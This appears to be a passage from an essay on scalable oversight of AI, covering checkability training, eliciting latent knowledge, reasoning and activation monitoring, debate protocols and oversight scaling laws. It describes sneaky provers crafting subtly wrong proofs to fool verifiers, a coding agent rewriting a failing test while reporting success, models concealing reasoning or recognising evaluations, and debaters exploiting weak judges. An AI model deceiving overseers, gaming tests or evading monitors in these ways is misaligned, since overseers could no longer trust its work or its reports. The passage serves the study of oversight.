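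Kirchner and colleagues proposed a remedy called checkability training, in which a strong model, the prover, has to write solutions that a much weaker one, the verifier, accepts. Ideally, the prover's solutions would be correct and the verifier would accept them (completeness), and the verifier would reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (soundness). For an overseer, perfect soundness would mean a false acceptance rate of zero, even against a system trying to get errors through.

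The training approximates these conditions by repeating four steps:

1. The prover writes solutions to problems with known answers, and a program marks them as correct or incorrect.
2. The verifier learns from these examples to give correct solutions higher scores.
3. The prover receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role.
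4. The new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, go into the training data for a fresh verifier.

More exactly, let V be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. Then

reward = V, if V is positive and the solution suits the role,

reward = −V, if V is positive and the solution does not suit the role,

reward = −1, if V is zero or negative.

A solution no more convincing than average therefore earns a fixed penalty, whether or not it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the maths.

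The sneaky solutions became subtler as training went on. In one problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover was correct until the last step, where it wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third round, checking the arithmetic alone would not reveal the mistake. The prover multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get 15 for Shawna, then multiplied 15 by five to get 75 for her father.

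### Whether people could judge the results

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions, again with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Across 15,983 judgements, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when they came from later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from the model before training, and many more of them were correct. This is encouraging because the training used no human ratings, yet making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check.

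There is less evidence about the sneaky solutions. In a pilot study with only ten people, participants seemed to find these solutions harder to judge after each round. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Training for checkability also made the helpful prover less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. The prover improved only about half as much. On the grade-school benchmark, it answered about 60% of the problems correctly, compared with 80% for the other model.

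The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced padded, nonsensical solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poor settings caused these failures.

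A more basic limitation is that the training requires problems with known answers. Overseers most need help with problems nobody has solved, and the method helps there only if clear writing learned on solved problems carries over. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this, as they used a single set of easy maths problems.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

The legibility tax may arise partly because the same text has to help the model find the answer and help the reader check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a separate model for each purpose, and Kim and Lee (2026) did so in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for accuracy alone. They then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them, without changing the final answers. Meanwhile, a "sneaky" translator tried to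 make wrong answers convincing.

The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the older method scored 22.3%. They acknowledge it may have scored low partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separation.

A translator that keeps the solver's answer has to explain that answer even when it is wrong. Kim and Lee's reward therefore penalises the translator for making a wrong answer more convincing than average. The translated solutions generally became shorter and better structured, but nobody tested whether people could judge them more accurately. Kim and Lee's main result also concerns only the final answer, so it doesn't show that the explanation reflects how the solver reached it.

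*Neural Interactive Proofs* argues that the type of game Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge a check even when the procedure specifies exactly what to check, and that an honest model may fail to answer a reasonable question well. It also distinguishes a guarantee against every strategy a prover could use from a low average error on a particular set of tasks. OpenAI's human results are of the second kind.

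Developers can also have one model question another's answer without retraining either. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested this on 513 very hard questions, with GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro checking. Answers with high confidence after this process were right 59.0% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the rest. This difference is useful for deciding which answers to examine first, but the figures imply that about 39% of the wrong answers were in the high-confidence group. On the 25 engineering questions, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others (31.2% against 55.6%).

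### The diamond and the camera

Checkability training assumes that the text the verifier sees contains enough to judge the answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when it doesn't. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems honest and safe.

In their thought experiment, a vault protects a diamond and the owner watches it through a camera. An AI model predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, the picture may still show the diamond in place. The model may use information about the tampering to make its prediction, but the owner sees a normal picture.

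The owner could train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond safe?", but would have to supply the correct answers for training while judging only from what the camera shows.

| What happens | Camera picture | Owner's label | Honest answer | Answer that matches the owner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
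| A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera | Diamond | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

In the first two cases, a model that reports the truth and a model that reports what the owner would believe give the same answers and get the same reward. If the training data includes the third case, which the owner has mislabelled, the honest model gets less reward. Leaving out such cases removes this penalty, but training still can't favour the honest model.

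This problem is harder than the faulty valve light at Three Mile Island because a valve does not adapt to a new sensor. The diamond's owner can add a second camera, but if the system earns reward whenever both cameras show the diamond, fooling both may be easier than protecting the diamond. A sensor that never affects the reward is more useful, like the supplied tests that exposed the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

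The problem covers only facts that the owner could understand. In a comment on ARC's announcement of the report, Ajeya Cotra, one of its authors, explained that the thief's technology could be too advanced for any human to understand. The owner could still understand that the diamond was gone, and the goal is to get that fact from the model.

When ARC offered prizes for solutions, it said in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the problem was unsolved in the worst case, because its researchers could imagine how each training method they had considered might produce a model that gave bad answers despite knowing better. ARC added that such situations might or might not come up in practice. The OpenAI models that seemed to know about flaws in their summaries but left them out of their critiques are a milder example of the same gap between what a model knows and what it reports.

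A later proposal, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks at why the picture appears normal. Researchers would first find the explanation for the diamond's appearance on camera in cases without tampering, then test whether it holds in a new case. If the picture looks the same but the cause inside the model has changed, the owner has a reason to investigate. Detecting that change requires looking inside the model.

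### Reading the model's reasoning

An overseer can also look at text that the model did not write to win approval. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and developers often base the reward on the final answer alone. Suppose a coding agent can't get its program to pass a test, so it rewrites the test. The agent may report only that all the tests pass but mention the change in its reasoning.

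This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer or action. A model may do some of the work without writing it down, and even a careful reader will miss that part. Lindsey warns that this is a growing concern as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning that looks innocent is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though these findings don't show that the models are hiding anything.

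Even faithful reasoning can be hard to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could reach the right answer from there. The study covered 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and logic problems. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker ones, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first.

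The models with short reasoning often skipped steps that a weaker reader needed, and those with more useful reasoning tended to ramble and repeat themselves. This resembles the choice between a full log and a readable summary of an agent's actions. More useful reasoning also seemed to help weak AI monitors check maths and logic, but it helped less with factual questions. The study did not include human readers.

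Developers could reward a model for clear or reassuring reasoning, but the reasoning would then become another output trained to please its reader. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pressure may limit performance and make a model more likely to hide its intentions. One way around this is to separate the solver from the translator, so that developers can train only the explanation and leave the solver's reasoning alone. But the overseer would need to see both the reasoning and the explanation, and the companies behind leading closed models often don't allow this. Roytburg and colleagues left those models out of their study because outside users receive only summaries of the reasoning.

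### Translating internal activity into text

Some researchers are trying to read information that a model doesn't put in its output. As a model processes text, its internal state takes the form of long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning these numbers into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the model's internal state.

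This reward does not depend on anyone's approval, which makes the descriptions very different from an ordinary answer. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand either. A description could contain a false detail and still allow a good reconstruction. The descriptions did become more informative during training, and the researchers used other methods to check the cases they reported.

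In one of these cases, Anthropic found in pre-release testing that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated without revealing this in its answers or written reasoning. An overseer would want to know this, because good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test.

Other tools pick out individual concepts from the middle of a model's processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of one such tool, the Jacobian lens. The original averages measurements from many positions in a text, and some of these are so noisy that they corrupt the result. The new version mostly discards the noisy ones and filters out spurious words. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but the researchers call the work preliminary.

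A detector that performs well in one setting may also fail in another. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that checks a model's activations for signs of bad behaviour. This kind of probe had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at separating good programs from bad ones written by a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models, whose misleading outputs nobody had intended. One possible explanation is that these small models did not internally represent their answers as wrong, which would leave the probe with nothing to detect.

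These methods would also lose much of their advantage if developers rewarded a model for producing reassuring readings, because training could then change the activations that the tool reads without changing the model's behaviour.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. For now, an overseer can investigate an output when these methods give an alarming reading, but should not accept an output because the reading looks normal.

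## Judging systems that are more capable than the judge

An AI system can be hard to supervise even if nobody has trained it to please its raters. It may know more than the overseer, reason better, or produce work faster than anyone can read it. These gaps often appear together but need different remedies.

### Less knowledge, less reasoning ability, less time

Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment for a rare disease. A doctor who hasn't seen the latest trial lacks knowledge, and may be able to judge the recommendation after reading the relevant page of the results. A doctor who has all the papers but can't follow the statistical argument lacks reasoning ability. Breaking the argument into simpler steps might help this doctor, but more papers won't. A doctor who could follow every step in a week but has ten minutes between patients lacks time, and mostly needs to know where to look.

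Researchers can easily create a knowledge gap in an experiment by hiding a text from the judge. It is much harder to set up an experiment in which the judge has the same information as the system but reasons less well. As a result, there is more evidence on judges who lack information than on judges who reason less well.

A capability gap does little harm if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In Fok and Weld's maze example, the judge can check the drawn path by following it.

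An overseer who accepts work usually has to judge that it contains no serious mistake. A single failed test can justify rejecting a program within a minute, but no single test can prove that a program has no bugs, so it can take weeks to justify accepting one. A formal proof removes this difficulty where a precise specification exists. Checking a research plan may be nearly as hard as producing one, because the overseer needs the same sense of what will work.

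When there is no proof, an overseer can get some assurance from a capable critic that stands to gain from finding a mistake. If the critic finds none, the work is more likely to be sound. Debate is a training method based on this idea.

### How debate chooses what the judge sees

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

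In the simplest experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing them. The debaters could influence the judge only by choosing which parts of the image it saw, because they could not alter the image.

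Debate can do the same for a long argument. Suppose an AI system, Alice, presents the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and her opponent, Bob, says it is wrong. The judge could check any one step but has no time for all of them. If the mistake is at step 700, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states her intermediate result after step 512. Bob agrees with it, so the mistake must be in steps 513 to 1,024.
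2. Alice states her result after step 768. Bob disputes it, which leaves steps 513 to 768.
3. Alice states her result after step 640. Bob agrees, which leaves steps 641 to 768.
4. After seven more halvings, only step 700 is left. Both accept the result after step 699, and the judge checks whether step 700 follows from it.

Ten halvings are enough because they can narrow 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps to one. A judge who checked ten steps at random would have about a 1% chance of finding the mistake. In Norman's terms, debate shortens the semantic distance by replacing a question about the whole calculation with one about a single step.

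The same process could work for software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI system proposes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, the coder defends it by tracing the calculation, and they eventually disagree about how a software library behaves. The person then only has to check which version of the library the company uses.

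Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an extremely long time.

But the procedure works only if the judge gets the last step right and Bob knows which intermediate results are wrong. If Alice and Bob share a mistaken belief, they will agree on a false result and the judge will never look at it. This is a particular risk when both debaters are copies of the same model.

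### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. In the standard example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding those factors.

Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of her ten statements is false. But to win, he has to choose a range that contains a factor, and finding one could take longer than the age of the universe. If he guesses wrong, Alice wins the debate because her statement about that range is true. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but she can still win by splitting an easy question into hard ones.

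Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this problem also arose naturally in practical work that Beth Barnes described in 2020. The problem gives an overseer less reason to rely on an opponent's check, because Bob's failure to find a mistake is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

An earlier protocol avoided the problem by dropping the halving. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater could win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form a person could judge. For a code change, this would mean documenting why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

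### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol keeps the narrowing, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

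In each round, Alice's reward is

reward = w × s × (v − p),

where p is Bob's probability that the claim is true. The value of v is 1 if the next level of the debate supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and in the last round it comes from the human judge. Alice chooses s, which is 1 if she says p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she says it is about right. The weight w grows as the debate approaches the human judgement.

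Now suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the whole argument is false, because he is sure that one claim is false. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages to zero. Alice therefore gains nothing on average from a flaw that she, like Bob, can't locate.

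Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average across questions, Bob can defend himself in this way against any strategy Alice uses. He needs more computation than Alice, but still a feasible amount. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

An honest Alice must meet stricter conditions. She must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cast only limited doubt on the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong can be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a modest number.

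Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most published studies find that a drug works, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be mistaken to overturn this claim, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In the 1,024-step calculation, a single mistake makes the result wrong. Each halving has a ρ of 2, because the whole is wrong if either half is. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. For ten halvings, the guaranteed minimum is 1/2,048, a signal so faint that it would be hard to train on.

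So the protocol suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence much better than those that rest on long chains of deduction. It rejects a correct argument that has no stable version, because it can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one. This keeps the overseer's false acceptance rate low, but it also means rejecting some good work.

The guarantee is a theorem about ideal training, and even the theory has been hard to get right. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

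The theorem also treats human judgement as the standard of truth, but real judges make mistakes even about simple claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for this in conversations between a person and one AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim would survive one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But if the person misunderstands the subject, the checks are not independent and may all fail for the same reason.

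### Experiments in which the debaters had a hidden text

The early experiments with people used hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which people read arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. They were about equally accurate with and without the arguments, even when each side could reply to the other. Earlier work had found that a single round of arguments did not help either.

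Michael and colleagues had more success with longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Two human debaters could read and quote the passage, but the judge could not read it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This arrangement, called consultancy, resembles the position of someone deciding whether to believe one chatbot. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Many of the errors in consultancy came from experts who obscured the relevant evidence, which is harder to do when an opponent can quote it.

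Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI systems in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor a debate. The figures for AI judges were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues found that training for approval made wrong answers harder to catch, but their evaluators heard only one side. When both sides become more persuasive, the side defending the correct answer may gain more.

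The debaters had a text that the judges lacked, and their quotations revealed parts of it, so these large gains don't show that debate helps people judge reasoning they couldn't follow. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, a quotation from a hidden text raises the best accuracy a judge could reach, but an argument about facts the judge already has does not. A good search tool might have helped the judges for the same reason.

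### Experiments without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues (2024) separated these two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Weaker AI models judged debates between stronger ones on reading questions whose text the judge couldn't see, and on other tasks, such as maths and programming, where the judge saw everything. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer. Compared with letting the judge answer directly, debate did better on the hidden-text questions, but the results on the other tasks were mixed.

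*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people without using a hidden text. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns each of up to 100 words. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people chose a statement before and after the discussion. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

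In the basic version, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which matches 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92. Among people who questioned a single AI consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but these people started below the 50% expected from guessing. Debate corrected some of their false beliefs but did not make them dependable judges, since their final score is still compatible with guessing (its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%).

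Confidence was more informative than among the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Of all the judgements people made after a debate, including those in the group versions, 61.3% were right. When people stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% of their judgements were right, but they were that confident in only 27.6% of cases. An organisation could accept these high-confidence judgements and send the rest for further review, but a quarter of those it accepted would be wrong.

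Combining several people's judgements also helped. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

| Study | Judge | What the debaters had that the judge lacked | Comparison | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
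| Michael and colleagues | People | The passage | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The passage | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | The passage | 48% (no help) | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Specialist knowledge | 41% (before debate) | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Greater general ability | 85% (before debate) | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Greater general ability | 85% (before debate) | 79% |

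The result with human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment still mostly concerns a gap in knowledge. The judges were not specialists, and the debaters could tell them things they didn't know. Unlike judges who see quotations from a real passage, they had no independent way to check these facts. Nobody has yet shown that debate reliably helps people who have all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, the situation that most worries people who expect AI to surpass human experts.

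### When weaker AI systems judge the debate

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI judges to do most of the work. The results above give some reason for caution. GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant, but other judges also failed to benefit. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

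Debate could also entrench an AI judge's mistakes. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, its accuracy on the specific statements fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% in the same situation. Instructing a model to hold a belief only imperfectly imitates a belief it already holds, so these figures may be weak evidence about a model's own misconceptions. But they suggest that a developer can't assume a protocol that works with one judge will work with another.

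Adding more copies of the same judge did not solve the problem. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that a second opinion is most useful when the second judge makes different errors.

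According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that without hidden information, debate helps only when the debaters can judge the answer better than the judge can. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way for a weak judge to decide which answers to reward in training. The judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, so any benefit must come from the debaters' arguments. Carro and colleagues describe recent work in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

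Alternatively, the two AI systems can cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. The paper reports an advantage over debate, particularly when the judge is much weaker than the systems. It argues that debate is too hard for weak judges because they have to resist persuasion as well as assess the evidence. However, cooperation could make it easier for two systems with the same blind spot, or the same unwanted goal, to leave out an important point.

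### How oversight success falls as the gap grows

Experiments with today's models can't directly test how people would oversee a far more capable system, so Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the trend. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI system, and give each an Elo score like those of chess players. In the standard Elo formula,

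chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)),

where the gap is the system's score minus the overseer's. Evenly matched players each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

These scores measure skill at a particular oversight game, not general ability. In Engels and colleagues' model, a system's score stays low and flat until its general ability reaches a certain level, then rises in a straight line until the system has mastered the game, and then levels off. A gap in general ability therefore does the most harm when it falls on the rising part of the line. If both sides have already mastered the game, a much more capable system gains no further advantage.

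They then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Each step can have a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. If four steps each succeed 85% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chain succeeds only about 52% of the time.

When the system being overseen was 400 points above its overseer in general ability, oversight had an estimated success rate of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game in which players try to expose others with hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates fell further when the system was stronger. Even in debate, the overseer would fail about half the time, which is too often to protect against a dangerous system.

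The same gap in ability can have very different effects depending on the task, so a developer has to measure oversight separately for each one. These figures should not be treated as forecasts, because the overseers were AI models and losing one of these games is not the same as accepting a wrong output at work. A single score for general ability also can't represent an overseer who reasons as well as the system but has less time. The estimates for stronger systems assume that the fitted lines continue to hold.

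### AI judges of safety research

Research proposals are hard to judge because nobody can look up the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge them as well as experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

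Researchers often disagreed, so the benchmark keeps only the clearest cases, 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, 68% after discussion when the researchers were strongly confident, and 77% for those 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

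Because the sample is small, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points either way, so almost all of them were statistically close to guessing. The human figure is also an estimate, since for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where someone had, agreement was 83%.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, judging 69% of them correctly. Given its overall score, this implies it was right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such pairs, models pay too much attention to how closely each proposal answers the question, though a proposal can do exactly what the question asks and still be a poor idea.

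Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

The evaluation organisation METR found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

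TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. *TasteVal* (2026) instead compares models with experts by the measured results of the experiments they design, and the best model did better than the experts. So AI judgement of research may already be good where results come back quickly. For proposals whose value may not become clear for years, replacing people with AI judges would mean using a judge that disagrees with experts about 40% of the time, without knowing which is right. Until someone can test those judgements against outcomes, it seems safer to have AI judges suggest considerations to people than to let the AI choose.

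### 53 seconds for each hour of work

Even an overseer with enough knowledge and reasoning ability may not have enough time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

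Suppose agents complete 20 tasks of this length overnight, and one person has an eight-hour day to review them. The agents have done work that would take skilled people 540 hours, so the overseer has

8 × 3,600 ÷ 540 ≈ 53 seconds

for each hour of that work, or 24 minutes per task. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment needed an average of 10.8 minutes to catch and repair a defect in one short function. And if the agents succeed only half the time on tasks of this length, about ten of the 20 outputs will be wrong.

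This is only an illustration, because a time horizon describes how long a task would take a person, which may have little to do with how long the result takes to check. Twenty-seven hours of work might produce a number that the overseer can confirm in a minute, or a program that takes a week to understand. The horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 53 seconds into anything from 23 seconds to two minutes. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

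The overseer could check a random sample of the 20 outputs properly instead of skimming them all. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the overseer can check about three outputs in eight hours. That sample has an 89% chance of including a wrong output if ten of the 20 are wrong, but only a 15% chance if one is. Sampling will therefore usually reveal that a system often fails, but it will probably miss a rare disaster. It also leaves 17 outputs unchecked, so the overseer should always examine the few that could do the most damage and sample from the rest.

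Sampling saves time but does not make up for a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. If the overseer recognises only half of the errors in the work they check, the chance of catching a single wrong output falls from 15% to 7.5%. The overseer may also find no errors in a sample and conclude that the system is reliable, when its errors are too subtle for them to see.

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. The same overseer with the same number of tasks would then have about five seconds for each hour of work, and random checks would cover a tenth of the share they cover now. This growth would affect debate much less, which is why *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how few questions the judge has to answer. A calculation of 10,240 steps needs 14 halvings instead of ten, and the judge still checks a single step, as long as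 one of the debaters can find the mistake and the judge can recognise it.
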